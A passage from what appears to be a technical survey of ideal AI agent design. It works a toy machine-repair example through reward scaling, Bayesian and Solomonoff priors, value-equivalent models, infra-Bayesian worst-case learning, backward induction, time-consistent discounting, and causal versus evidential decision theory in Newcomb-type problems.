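| The history ends and earns nothing more | 1 | 2/3 |
| The history continues in the worst possible way | 1 | 4/3 |
| The remaining probabilities are scaled up to 1 | 1 | 2 |

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. They also admit that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst. Their worst-case value does have a technical advantage, because under suitable conditions a program can approximate it from below. This isn't always possible when the missing probability is interpreted as death. If 0 is one of the possible rewards and none are negative, the two interpretations give the same value, because the worst continuation then gives zero reward, as death does.

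If missing probability does mean death, the zero point of the reward scale can change which action the agent prefers. If we subtract 1 from both rewards in the example, action 1 gives a reward of 0 and action 2 gives a reward of 1. Always taking action 1 is then worth 0 and always taking action 2 is worth 1/3, so the agent prefers the action that may kill it. This is consistent with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which allows us to add the same constant to the utility of every complete history, because subtracting 1 from the reward at each step lowers the utility of a long history more than that of a short one. With negative rewards, an agent can even do best by ending its history as soon as possible. A designer who builds utility out of rewards and allows histories to end therefore has to decide how good one more step of existence is compared with none.

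## Choosing the world model

So far we have given the repair agent its world model. A designer who knows the environment can specify an ideal agent this way. Otherwise, the designer can give the agent a class of possible environments and require it to infer from its observations which one it is in.

### Does an ideal agent have to learn?

Dovetail mostly leaves out how an agent learns its world model. Its page *World model* says that a typical agent would start with a class of possible worlds and do something like Bayesian updating as observations arrive. But Dovetail expects to get many of its results just by assuming that the agent has a reasonable model, whether the agent started with it or learned it by some unspecified process. The model must still be one that an agent could learn from limited data in limited time.

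Learning is central in Marcus Hutter's tradition because AIXI has to do well across all computable environments without knowing at the start which one it is in.

The two views are closer than they look. Even the repair agent, which knows everything except the fault, has to update its beliefs, because testing first is worth 0.81 only if the agent responds to the reading. Levine also points out that an agent unsure of how its environment works can treat the unknown quantities as part of the hidden state. Suppose the test is equally likely to be 90% accurate or no better than a coin toss. The hidden state then contains two facts, the fault and the quality of the test, and one rule updates the agent's beliefs about both. (Testing first would be worth 0.63 in this case, which is still better than repairing at once.)

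Researchers still disagree about where the starting probabilities come from. Dovetail assumes that they are reasonable, while those in Hutter's tradition try to derive them from a general principle.

### Updating on an observation

Levine's update has two stages. The agent first works out how its last action may have changed the hidden state, which gives it a belief q̄(z) about each state z just before the next observation. When the observation x arrives, the agent multiplies each belief by the probability of x in that state, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

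q(z) = p(x | z) · q̄(z) / Σ p(x | z′) · q̄(z′)

Testing the machine doesn't change its fault, so the beliefs before the reading are still 0.6 and 0.4.

| Reading | Joint probability with fault A | Joint probability with fault B | Total | Belief after the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A" | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | 0.58 | Fault A: 0.54/0.58, about 0.93 |
| "B" | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 0.42 | Fault B: 0.36/0.42, about 0.86 |

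The reading "B" is less convincing because fault B was less likely to begin with. A late repair is worth 0.9, so following the reading is worth about 0.84 after "A" and 0.77 after "B". Weighted by the probabilities of the two readings, 0.58 and 0.42, these average 0.81, as before.

The belief update doesn't use utilities, so two agents with opposite goals but the same starting beliefs should draw the same conclusion from the same reading.

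### Bayesian mixtures

The same calculation works for any list of candidate environments. Let ν(x ‖ a) be the probability that environment ν produces the observations x if the agent takes the actions a. The agent gives each candidate a starting weight w, and predicts with the weighted average:

ξ(x ‖ a) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x ‖ a)

This average is a Bayesian mixture. After each observation, candidates that gave it a high probability gain weight and the others lose weight. The repair agent's beliefs about the two faults already form a small Bayesian mixture.

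If the true environment μ is on the list, the mixture gives every possible record at least w(μ) times the probability that μ gives it, because μ is one of the terms in the sum and no term is negative. The surprise of an event is −log₂ of the probability that the agent gave it, so the mixture's total surprise can exceed that of an agent that knew μ from the start by at most log₂(1/w(μ)) bits. On a machine with fault B, our agent's excess would never pass log₂(1/0.4), or about 1.32 bits, however many times it ran the test.

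Everything therefore depends on which environments are on the list and how much weight they get.

### Solomonoff's universal prior

Ray Solomonoff proposed a list in 1964 that is meant to serve for any prediction problem. It contains every environment that a computer program can describe, including those that involve chance. Let K(ν) be the length in bits of the shortest program for ν on some fixed universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The weight of ν is then

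w(ν) = 2^−K(ν)

so each extra bit halves the weight. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) traces the idea to two old maxims: the paper credits Ockham for the preference for simple hypotheses and Epicurus for keeping every hypothesis that fits the observations.

A second construction, used to predict a sequence of bits, runs the machine on a program whose bits are chosen by random coin flips. M(z) is the probability that the output begins with z. A particular program of ℓ bits has probability 2^−ℓ, so short programs again get more weight. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) notes that M agrees with the weighted mixture up to a constant factor.

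The main result about this prior follows from the limit on surprise. If the true environment has weight 2^−K(μ), the total expected excess surprise is at most K(μ) bits. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives the inequality for converting this to squared error, which is at most ln 2 times the excess in bits. Add up the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities at every step, forever, and the expected total is at most

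K(μ) · ln 2

as *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* states it. For an environment with a 1,000-bit description, the total is at most 693. A prediction that is off by 0.1 uses up at least 0.01 of this, so the agent can expect to be that far off on at most 69,300 steps out of infinitely many. A counting argument in the same paper shows that, for most environments, a number of errors proportional to K(μ) is unavoidable.

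This is a strong guarantee for a predictor that starts with no knowledge of its subject. But it limits the number of errors, not when they happen, so it is useful mainly for long sequences with short descriptions. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, which argues for the theory, lists the prediction of short sequences among the theory's drawbacks. The guarantee also covers only the observations that follow from the actions the agent actually takes, and no program can compute the prior exactly.

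### The choice of programming language

The length of a program depends on the language. A program in one universal language can run in another if we add a translator in front, so the shortest descriptions in the two languages differ by at most the length of a translator, which is the same for every environment. The guarantee therefore still holds if we change the language, with a constant added to K(μ).

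In a short problem, that constant can determine which repair the agent makes. Suppose a language needs 10 more bits to describe fault B than fault A. The prior then favours fault A by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to 1. Our agent repairs for A without testing, expecting to succeed 99.9% of the time, but succeeds only 60% of the time. In a language with the opposite bias, it repairs for B and succeeds 40% of the time. Each reading of "B" multiplies the odds in favour of fault B by 9, so four such readings in a row would overcome the bias towards A, but the agent never takes a reading because its prior makes testing seem not worthwhile.

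*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* suggests a partial remedy, giving the machine all our prior knowledge as an extra input and measuring the length of programs that can use it. With the workshop's records of past faults as input, the two faults would get sensible probabilities, but the good predictions would then come more from the records than from the universal prior.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, describes a philosophical disagreement about the choice of prior. On the "Bayesian establishment view", inductive reasoning is justified only relative to the assumptions one starts with, so no prior is universal. Advocates of Solomonoff's approach hope for a solution to the problem of induction that doesn't depend on such assumptions. His prior's dependence on the choice of language counts against this hope, at least for agents with short lives. Good long-run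 performance doesn't single out one prior either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that some predictors have the same optimality properties as Solomonoff's but aren't mixtures of his kind.

### What counts as accurate

Learning improves a model, but a designer still has to decide how good a model must be to count as ideal. The strictest standard would be an isomorphism, in which each state of the world has its own counterpart in the model and the counterparts change exactly as the states do. *World model* rejects this standard because an agent typically can't hold a perfect copy of the world in its mind.

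A homomorphism is a simplification that preserves structure. It may merge many states of the world into one state of the model, but only if the merged states all respond to each action in the same way. Our model of the machine merges every arrangement of dust, paint and screws that goes with fault A into a single state. If a repair for A always fixes such a machine, the simplification loses nothing relevant. But if 5% of these machines have a seized bolt that makes the repair fail, the outcome depends on a detail that the model leaves out, so the model is not a homomorphism. Dovetail considers homomorphisms too strict as well in most cases, since we want to allow models to be somewhat wrong.

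Dovetail therefore expects a useful definition to include an error parameter. This could be a number ε that limits how wrong the model may be. It could also be a partial ordering, because one model may be more accurate about the faults and another about the test, so that neither is more accurate overall.

A common measure of error for probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average excess surprise of someone who uses the model's probabilities s when the true ones are r:

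KL(r ‖ s) = Σ r(z) · log₂(r(z)/s(z))

If the true probability of fault A is 0.6 and the model gives it 0.5, the divergence is only 0.03 bits. But a small divergence doesn't guarantee a good decision. The agent repairs for A immediately if its model gives fault A a probability above 0.81, repairs for B immediately if that probability is below 0.19, and otherwise tests first.

| Model's probability of fault A | Divergence from the truth (bits) | Plan the agent chooses | Actual expected utility |
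|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | Test first | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | Test first | 0.81 |
| 0.85 | 0.26 | Repair for A at once | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | Test first | 0.81 |

The model with 0.2 is about twice as far from the truth as the model with 0.85, and it gives the wrong fault the higher probability. Yet the owner loses nothing by using it and loses 0.21 by using the closer model.

### Getting right only what affects value

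This suggests judging a model by the use that a planner makes of it. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn the idea into a definition. They start from a calculation that many planners repeat. The planner has an estimate v(s) of how good each state s is, and improves it by looking one step ahead:

new v(s) = average of r(s, a) + γ · v(s′)

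Here the policy supplies the action a, the model supplies the reward r and the next state s′, and γ is the discount on future rewards. Two models are value equivalent with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions v if this calculation gives the same result in both for every policy and function in those sets.

Comparing the values of whole policies in the repair problem illustrates the idea, although Grimm and colleagues assume that the agent can see the state, which the repair agent can't. Testing first and following the reading is worth 0.81 whatever the probability of fault A, because the test is equally accurate for both faults. A model that only has to give the correct value for this policy can therefore assign any probability to fault A. If the model must also give the correct value for repairing for A without testing, that probability has to be 0.6.

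In general, fewer models qualify as we add policies and functions, and if we include all of them, only the true model is left. For an environment with ten states and three actions, the transition probabilities contain 270 free numbers. Requiring a model to agree with the true one on three suitably independent policies and five independent functions leaves at most 150 of these free, and with ten functions, none are free. An exact model is thus the special case of value equivalence for an agent that might evaluate any policy for any purpose.

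A limited agent can gain from the weaker requirement. The usual way to learn a model is maximum likelihood, which picks the model that gives the observed transitions the highest probability. Grimm and colleagues prove that this method can miss a value-equivalent model even when one is available, because it ignores which errors matter. They collected data by acting at random, learned a model by each method, planned with each model and scored the resulting policies in the real environment. When the models were too simple to capture everything, the value-equivalent ones led to better policies in two small test environments, a set of connected rooms and a catching game, especially when the models were most restricted. They conjecture that the same principle underlies MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned to play board games and video games by planning with a learned model.

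The drawback is that such a model is accurate only for a particular purpose. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), a follow-up, counts the model's ability to ignore aspects of the environment unrelated to the task as an advantage. But if the owner later decides that the repair must also be quiet, a model that leaves out noise can't help the agent plan for this.

Value equivalence also requires the designer to settle the relevant values before the model. We relied on the opposite order when choosing the value representation, because defining utility on states of the world required a model rich enough to contain whatever the owner cares about. A value-equivalent model keeps only what the given values require, so a designer who is still unsure about the utility function has reason to prefer a model that is accurate about more than the current task.

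### Predicting the effects of actions

A model may predict its data perfectly and still lead the agent to the wrong action. Suppose our agent learns from the log of an experienced mechanic who can tell the two faults apart by their sound. The mechanic repairs for A only when the fault is A, so every repair for A in the log succeeds. A model that has learned to continue the log will assign probability 1 to success after any repair for A. If the agent plans with this probability, it will repair for A at once and succeed only 60% of the time.

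The log answers one question and the agent needs the answer to another. Someone who reads that the mechanic repaired for A learns something about the fault:

P(success | the mechanic repaired for A) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

An agent that simply decides to repair for A learns nothing about the fault by doing so, and the original probabilities still apply:

P(success if the agent repairs for A) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

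In each line, the first product is for fault A and the second for fault B.

Levine explains the difference with a causal Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each variable has its own mechanism. An intervention replaces the mechanism of one variable and leaves the others unchanged. Smoke is evidence of fire, but making smoke with a smoke machine doesn't make a fire more likely. Similarly, the green light on our machine is evidence that the machine works if it comes on by itself, but not if someone switches it on by hand.

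A planner needs predictions of the second kind. Levine's notation expresses them, because an action enters the model only through the transition rule T, which describes what the action changes. Work in Hutter's tradition marks the same distinction with the double bar in ν(x ‖ a), where the agent supplies the actions a and ν predicts only the observations x.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) deliberately depart from this in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. They study agents that predict their own actions along with their observations, and so treat an action as evidence about the world. They argue that this is reasonable when the environment contains similar agents, because an agent's own choice is then a clue to what the others will choose. Treating actions as evidence would be a mistake with the mechanic's log unless the agent's own choices also tracked the fault.

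Correct predictions about interventions also help an agent when its surroundings change. If someone rewires a thermostat from a heater to an air conditioner, it will make a cold room colder, because it has no model of what its output does. To cope with such rewiring, an agent would need to track which mechanism does what, and there are theorems to this effect about sufficiently competent agents.

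### When the true environment is not in the class

The guarantees for Bayesian mixtures require the true environment to be in the class with a weight above zero. This condition is called realizability, or a grain of truth. Meulemans and colleagues note that if it holds, the predictions converge to the truth even in an environment that keeps changing.

Without it, more evidence can make the agent more wrong. Suppose our agent is certain that the test is 90% accurate and that its errors are independent, when in fact the needle is stuck at "B". After three readings of "B", the agent gives fault B a probability of 0.998. The readings contained no information, so the real probability is still 0.4.

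Sometimes the predictions never settle. For example, machines might reach the workshop in runs: one with fault A, two with B, four with A, eight with B, and so on. The agent assumes that each fault is an independent draw at some fixed rate, with all rates equally likely at first. After 63 machines it gives fault A a probability of 0.34, but the next 64 machines all have fault A. It then gives fault A a probability of 0.67, but the next 128 all have fault B. The harm here is limited. Both probabilities lie between 0.19 and 0.81, so the agent keeps testing first and earns an average of 0.81 per machine, while someone who had spotted the pattern could earn almost 1.

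A designer could add the stuck needle and the doubling runs to the class, but could not add everything else that might go wrong. Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that any class containing an exact description of the physical world would be too large to use, because the world involves far more computation than the agent does. Solomonoff's class contains every computable environment, but no real agent can use all of it.

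### Sets of probabilities

If the agent has no good grounds for choosing one probability distribution, its model can instead contain a set of distributions, an approach called imprecise probability. Economists call this sort of ignorance Knightian uncertainty. The usual rule for acting on such a model is the worst-case rule that Wyeth and Hutter applied to missing probability.

For example, suppose the agent knows that fault A has probability 0.6 but knows only that the test is between 60% and 90% accurate. In the worst case, testing first is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Repairing at once is worth 0.6, so the agent does that. A Bayesian agent that considered all accuracies in the range equally likely would use the average, 75%, value testing first at 0.675, and run the test.

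Appel and Kosoy develop this into a theory of learning. In their framework, a model assigns to each action a set of distributions over observations, and an environment is consistent with the model if its actual distribution always lies in the set. The distribution can vary in any way within the set, even adversarially in response to the agent's past actions. In one of their examples, a household robot can predict its own movements fairly well with fixed probabilities, but can narrow people's behavior only to a set of distributions.

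A model of this kind is a constraint, and several constraints can be true at once. Over a long series of machines, the test may be right at least 80% of the time, and so also at least 60% of the time, whatever else varies. The best plan has a worst-case value of 0.6 under the 60% model and 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 under the 80% model. Appel and Kosoy define regret for each model as the shortfall from this worst-case value, so an agent with low regret for both must earn nearly 0.72 per machine on average. It can do this without a full description of the environment, as long as it knows this one useful fact about the test.

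To learn which constraints hold, the method runs a kind of prediction market. Each model has a bettor, who bets against the market's odds when they conflict with the model. The method sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the odds kept violating a true constraint, its bettor would eventually own more than this total. That is impossible, so the odds must eventually satisfy every true constraint. Another bettor profits whenever the market overestimates the agent's reward. Without this bettor, the odds could settle on a reward of 0.9 for an action that always gives 0.8, since both numbers satisfy the constraint "at least 0.7".

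Appel and Kosoy prove that in two important settings total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds T. In one of these, the agent plays many episodes in an environment with finitely many states, and the best earlier bound grew as T to the power 2/3. With 100 times as many episodes, the new bound on average regret per episode falls to about a tenth, and the old one to between a fifth and a quarter. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can achieve the same bound.

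### Updating a set of probabilities

An agent may abandon a good plan halfway through if it updates a set of distributions in the obvious way, by applying Bayes' rule to each one. Suppose the test is 90% accurate again, and the agent knows only that the probability of fault A is between 0.3 and 0.95. Testing first and following the reading guarantees 0.81, more than any other plan. If the reading is "B", updating each distribution separately puts the probability of fault B anywhere from 0.32 to 0.95. Repairing for B then guarantees only a 32% chance of success, while tossing a coin between the two repairs guarantees 50%, so the agent tosses the coin. An agent that does this after every "B" guarantees itself only 0.54 at the outset.

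Infra-Bayesianism, a framework that grew out of Vanessa Kosoy's research on learning and AI alignment, avoids this with a different update. As Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, each distribution also keeps the probability it gave the observation and the value it predicted for the outcomes that the observation has ruled out. In our example, the observation rules out the outcomes with the reading "A", after which the agent would have repaired for A.

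| Probability of fault A | Value if the reading had been "A" | Total if the agent repairs for B after "B" | Total if it tosses a coin after "B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.243 | 0.243 + 0.567 = 0.81 | 0.243 + 0.297 = 0.54 |
| 0.95 | 0.770 | 0.770 + 0.040 = 0.81 | 0.770 + 0.063 = 0.83 |

Repairing for B has a worst case of 0.81 and the coin has one of 0.54, so the agent keeps to its plan. If every set contains a single distribution, the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

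### Objections to planning for the worst case

An infra-Bayesian agent can have many hypotheses, with ordinary weights, and it assumes the worst only within each of them. Some hypotheses limit how bad things can get, and the agent can learn that they hold. The complaint that an agent planning for the worst would never do anything, because anything might go wrong, therefore rests on a misreading of the proposal.

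A more serious objection is that caution can reduce an agent's reward. Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learner and tested it on a choice between two options, one that gives a reward 70% of the time and one that does so 30% of the time. In "risky" worlds, the better option also carries some chance of a loss of 1,000. Unlike the Bayesian agents, the infra-Bayesian agent had no probability for being in a risky world.

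| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.4 |

The Bayesian agents in this table always choose the option with the highest expected reward. The worst-case rule did much better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the correct prior, and in mostly safe worlds it did far worse than the latter. The experiment involved one simple repeated choice, so it is only weak evidence of how the trade-off would look in larger problems.

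The repair problem has the same trade-off. If the test is between 60% and 90% accurate, the cautious agent repairs at once. This gains 0.06 if the accuracy is really 60%, and loses 0.21 if it is 90%. Whether caution is worthwhile depends on how likely each accuracy is, which the agent's model does not include. The rule is defensible as a way to secure a guarantee, but not as the way to do best on average.

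The guarantee also holds only if the truth satisfies the constraints. An agent that assumes an accuracy of at least 60% has no protection against a stuck needle. This problem is smaller than it was for a Bayesian mixture, because constraints are easier to get right than complete descriptions, but the designer still has to decide which possibilities to leave out. A wider set is more likely to include the truth but guarantees less. If the accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100%, testing first would guarantee nothing, and the agent would never use the test, however good it was.

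An imprecise model also restricts the choice of planner. A planner that simply picks the plan with the highest expected utility needs each plan to have a single value, but a set of probability distributions gives each plan a range of values. The planner therefore needs a further rule to compare plans, such as ranking them by their worst-case expected utility.

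## Choosing the planner

An agent with values and a world model still needs a procedure for choosing actions. An ideal planner compares every policy for the agent's whole life and selects one with the highest expected utility, if one exists. A continuous utility function ensures that one does. Exact maximisation is the usual standard, though some designers prefer planners that deliberately stop short of the maximum.

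### Backward induction

Scoring every policy separately repeats a lot of work, because many policies differ in only a few situations. Backward induction finds a best policy by starting from the last decision. Let V(h) be the expected utility of acting as well as possible after history h. Let Q(h, a) be the expected utility of taking action a after h and acting as well as possible from then on.

1. For every complete history, set V(h) to its expected utility, averaging over the hidden states that the agent still considers possible.
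2. Go back one decision. For each action a, average the values of the histories that could follow, where x is the next observation: Q(h, a) = Σ P(x | h, a) · V(hax).
3. Record the action with the highest Q, and set V(h) to that number.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until you reach the start.

The equations in steps 2 and 3 together form the Bellman equation, which bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman. The recorded actions make up the policy. For the repair problem, with the beliefs already worked out for each reading, the calculation runs as follows:

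| History so far | Action | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, reading "A" | Repair for A | 0.93 × 0.9 | **0.84** |
| Test, reading "A" | Repair for B | 0.07 × 0.9 | 0.06 |
| Test, reading "B" | Repair for A | 0.14 × 0.9 | 0.13 |
| Test, reading "B" | Repair for B | 0.86 × 0.9 | **0.77** |
| Start | Repair for A | 0.6 × 1 | 0.6 |
| Start | Repair for B | 0.4 × 1 | 0.4 |
| Start | Test | 0.58 × 0.84 + 0.42 × 0.77 | **0.81** |

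The best policy is to test first and follow the reading.

This method assumes that the agent will weigh outcomes at later steps as it does now. It also assumes that the environment responds only to the actions the agent takes, not to predictions of them or to what the agent would have done in other circumstances. Most disagreements about ideal planning concern cases where one of these assumptions fails.

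### Why an exact planner seeks information

Suppose we replace the planner with one that looks only one step ahead and keep the agent's beliefs and utilities the same. Running the test repairs nothing at the first step, so this planner assigns it a value of 0. The agent therefore repairs for A immediately and gets 0.6 on average, 0.21 less than with the exact planner.

The exact planner runs the test even though nothing in its utility function rewards knowledge. Waiting a step and then repairing for A without a reading would be worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The reading raises this to 0.81, so the information is worth 0.27. Subtracting the 0.06 lost to the delay leaves the gain of 0.21.

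The same calculation shows when a test isn't worth running. If the test were right 60% of the time or less, neither reading would change the agent's choice of repair, so the test would be worth nothing. It has to be right more than two thirds of the time to make up for the delay. An exact planner also stops testing when another test would lower the plan's value. If there were a third step, at which a successful repair was worth 0.81, always testing twice would raise the chance of success only from 90% to 91.8% (assuming independent errors) and lower the plan's value to 0.74.

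Levine contrasts this with active inference, an approach from neuroscience in which agents value information directly, as a cheaper substitute for planning ahead.

### The size of the planning tree

The computation needed for exact planning grows exponentially with the number of steps. With 4 actions and 10 possible observations, each step multiplies the number of histories by 40, so 10 steps produce 40¹⁰, or about 10¹⁶, histories. A computer that evaluated a billion histories per second would take about four months for 10 steps and 13 years for 11.

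Backward induction still takes far less computation than scoring every policy. A deterministic policy for this problem must specify an action for each of about 1.1 billion situations, so the number of such policies has about 669 million digits.

### Horizon and discounting

If a task has no last step, backward induction has no starting point, and the total reward may be infinite. The designer must therefore decide how much weight to give later rewards. This decision belongs to the value representation, but some weightings lead a planner to abandon its own earlier plans.

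The most common choice is geometric discounting, which multiplies a reward by a number γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. The Bellman equation then becomes

Q(h, a) = average of r + γ · V(hax)

where r is the reward at the current step. With γ = 0.9, rewards 44 or more steps away carry less than 1% of the total weight, so the agent can ignore them at little cost. The number of steps that matter in this sense is the agent's effective horizon. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) gives the corresponding equations for any discount sequence that is time-consistent, meaning that it never gives the agent a reason to change its plan merely because time has passed.

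Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, work out exactly which rules have this property. Let d(k, t) be the weight that the agent gives at time k to a reward at time t. The rule is time-consistent if and only if, for every k, there is a number α such that

d(k, t) = α · d(1, t) for all t from k onwards.

As the agent gets older, it may only multiply all its original weights by the same factor, so the same plan still scores highest.

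| Rule | Weight at time k of a reward at time t | Time-consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | γ^(t − k) | Yes |
| Fixed lifetime | 1 up to a fixed date, then 0 | Yes |
| Moving horizon | 1 for the next H steps, then 0 | No |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + κ(t − k)), where κ sets the impatience | No |

If a reward's weight depends only on its delay, geometric discounting is the only consistent rule, as the economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955. Rewards that are one and two steps away now will be zero and one step away at the next step. Their relative weight must stay the same, so each extra step of delay must reduce the weight by the same proportion.

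Hyperbolic discounting breaks this rule, and economists often use it to explain why people change their minds. Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but after 30 days they would rather have $100 at once than $110 the next day. With κ = 1 per day, the two amounts are initially worth 110/32 = 3.44 and 100/31 = 3.23, so the agent plans to wait for the $110. After 30 days, they are worth 110/2 = 55 and 100, so the agent takes the $100.

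A moving horizon can do much more damage. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, an agent can collect a single reward whenever it likes, and the reward grows from 1/2 at the first step to 2/3, 3/4 and so on. An agent that counts only the current step and the next one always plans to collect at the next step. When that step arrives, the agent prefers the one after it, so it waits forever and earns nothing. An agent that discounts geometrically with γ = 0.9 collects 3/4 at the third step.

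Game-playing programs often search to a fixed depth, which amounts to a moving horizon, but they rarely behave this badly. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that most strategic games don't have rewards like those in the example. They also prove that the loss from inconsistency is small if the weights change little from one step to the next, so rounding errors do little harm.

A fixed lifetime avoids the problem but requires the designer to know the lifetime in advance. The designer can instead use a consistent rule that makes the agent more patient with age, which *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) describes as an effective way to discount. For example, an agent could always give a reward at time t the weight 1/t². At time 1, a reward at the next step counts a quarter as much as a current one, and at time 100 it counts 98% as much.

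An agent that knows its weights will change can treat its future selves as other players in a game. Suppose that at step 1 it weights the rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 by 2, 1 and 2, but that at step 2 it will weight the rewards at steps 2 and 3 by 3 and 1. At step 1 it can take a reward of 4 and get nothing later, or it can take a reward of 1 and then choose either 3 at step 2 and nothing at step 3, or 1 at step 2 and 3 at step 3.

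The agent's present weights make the first option worth 8 and the longest sequence worth 2 + 1 + 6 = 9. But at step 2, the agent would value the immediate 3 at 9 and the longer sequence at 6, so it would take the 3. The whole plan would then be worth 5 by its present weights. A sophisticated agent foresees this and takes the 4.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that, under their assumptions, there is always a plan that no future self wants to abandon. But there may be several such plans, and some may be worth more than others. Lattimore and Hutter see this as another reason to choose a time-consistent rule in the first place.

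### Actions as interventions or as evidence

Choosing a planner also means choosing what the agent may infer from its own actions. In the example of the mechanic's log, the agent chose the wrong repair because it treated an action as evidence about the fault. In other cases, philosophers have disagreed for decades about whether treating an action as evidence is a mistake.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, put the two main positions in the same notation. Let s be a hidden state that may influence both the agent's action a and its next observation x. An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of the observation given the action:

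P(x | a) = Σ P(x | s, a) · P(s | a)

An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) treats the action as an intervention:

P(x | do(a)) = Σ P(x | s, a) · P(s)

The only difference is in the last term. The evidential agent updates its belief about the hidden state on the action it is considering, and the causal agent doesn't. In the repair problem, the two agents agree.

They disagree about Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a predictor predicted that the agent would take only the opaque box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both. The predictor set the contents before the agent chooses. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, and the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty before we consider the agent's choice.

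| | Take the opaque box only | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | 0.99 × 1,000,000 = **$990,000** | 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $11,000 |
| CDT | 0.5 × 1,000,000 = $500,000 | 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 1,001,000 = **$501,000** |

The causal agent takes both boxes no matter how likely it thinks the opaque box is to be full, because its choice can't change what is inside and the other box always adds $1,000. The evidential agent takes only the opaque box as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Because the predictor only has to be slightly better than chance, Everitt and colleagues argue that problems with this structure are fairly common. For example, employers predict whether staff will be trustworthy, and a predictor with access to an AI's source code could do much better than chance.

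The main argument for taking one box is that people who do so end up richer. Everitt and colleagues hold that what matters is "whether you win", meaning whether you get the most utility. Defenders of CDT reply that the predictor rewards people for a disposition they had before the choice. Among people whose boxes hold the same amounts, those who take both always leave with $1,000 more.

This makes it unclear what winning should mean. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that authors often claim one theory outperforms another without defining good performance. Sjölander proposes judging a theory by how a population would fare if an intervention made everyone in it follow that theory. In Newcomb's problem, the result could depend on whether the intervention came before or after the prediction.

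In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) argues that causal decision theory (CDT) gives the right answer to Newcomb's problem once we specify how the predictor works. A realistic predictor would rely on statistical patterns in people's histories, and Neal thinks taking both boxes is clearly rational in that case. A nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the chooser's thoughts. If the simulation would be conscious, the chooser can't tell whether it is the real participant or the simulation, and the simulation's choice does cause the box to be full or empty.

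If the two possibilities are equally likely and the chooser cares only about what the real participant receives, taking one box has an expected causal benefit of 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500, so even a causal agent takes one box. This makes the original example much weaker, but it depends on a disputed view of consciousness. Aryal and colleagues hold instead that both theories misrepresent the causal structure of the problem.

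EDT also has difficulties. In the toxoplasmosis problem, half of all people have a parasite that attracts them to cats and makes them ill, which lowers their utility by 10. Infected people pet a kitten 80% of the time and healthy people 20% of the time. Petting raises utility by 1 and has no effect on infection.

An evidential agent calculates that petting is worth 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 and not petting is worth −2, so it leaves the kitten alone. A causal agent keeps its probability of infection at one half and values petting at −4 and not petting at −5, so it pets the kitten. Everitt and colleagues count this in CDT's favour. In a similar case, a genetic lesion makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. Sjölander analyses this as ordinary confounding, in which a common cause creates a correlation that the action itself doesn't produce.

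Defenders of EDT can reply that the parasite presumably works by creating an urge to pet. An agent that has already noticed whether it has this urge learns nothing more about infection from its choice. This is a good reply if the agent can observe every way the parasite influences it, but an agent with limited insight into its own workings may not be able to.

### Planning over several steps

Everitt and colleagues extend both theories to agents that act repeatedly. Each extension uses backward induction, but with a different probability for the next observation:

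| Theory | Probability of the next observation | What the agent treats as new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Action-evidential | P(x \| h, a) | Its next action |
| Policy-evidential | P(x \| h, a, π) | Its next action and its policy for all later steps |
| Causal | P(x \| h, do(a)) | Neither |

All three agents treat their past actions as evidence. There is only one causal version, because intervening on later actions provides no evidence about the next observation. Everitt and colleagues prove that a policy-causal agent would be identical to the ordinary causal agent.

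The two evidential versions come apart if the agent can look inside the opaque box before choosing. Here are their values for four policies, with a predictor that is right 99% of the time:

| Policy | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't look, take one box | $990,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | $11,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |
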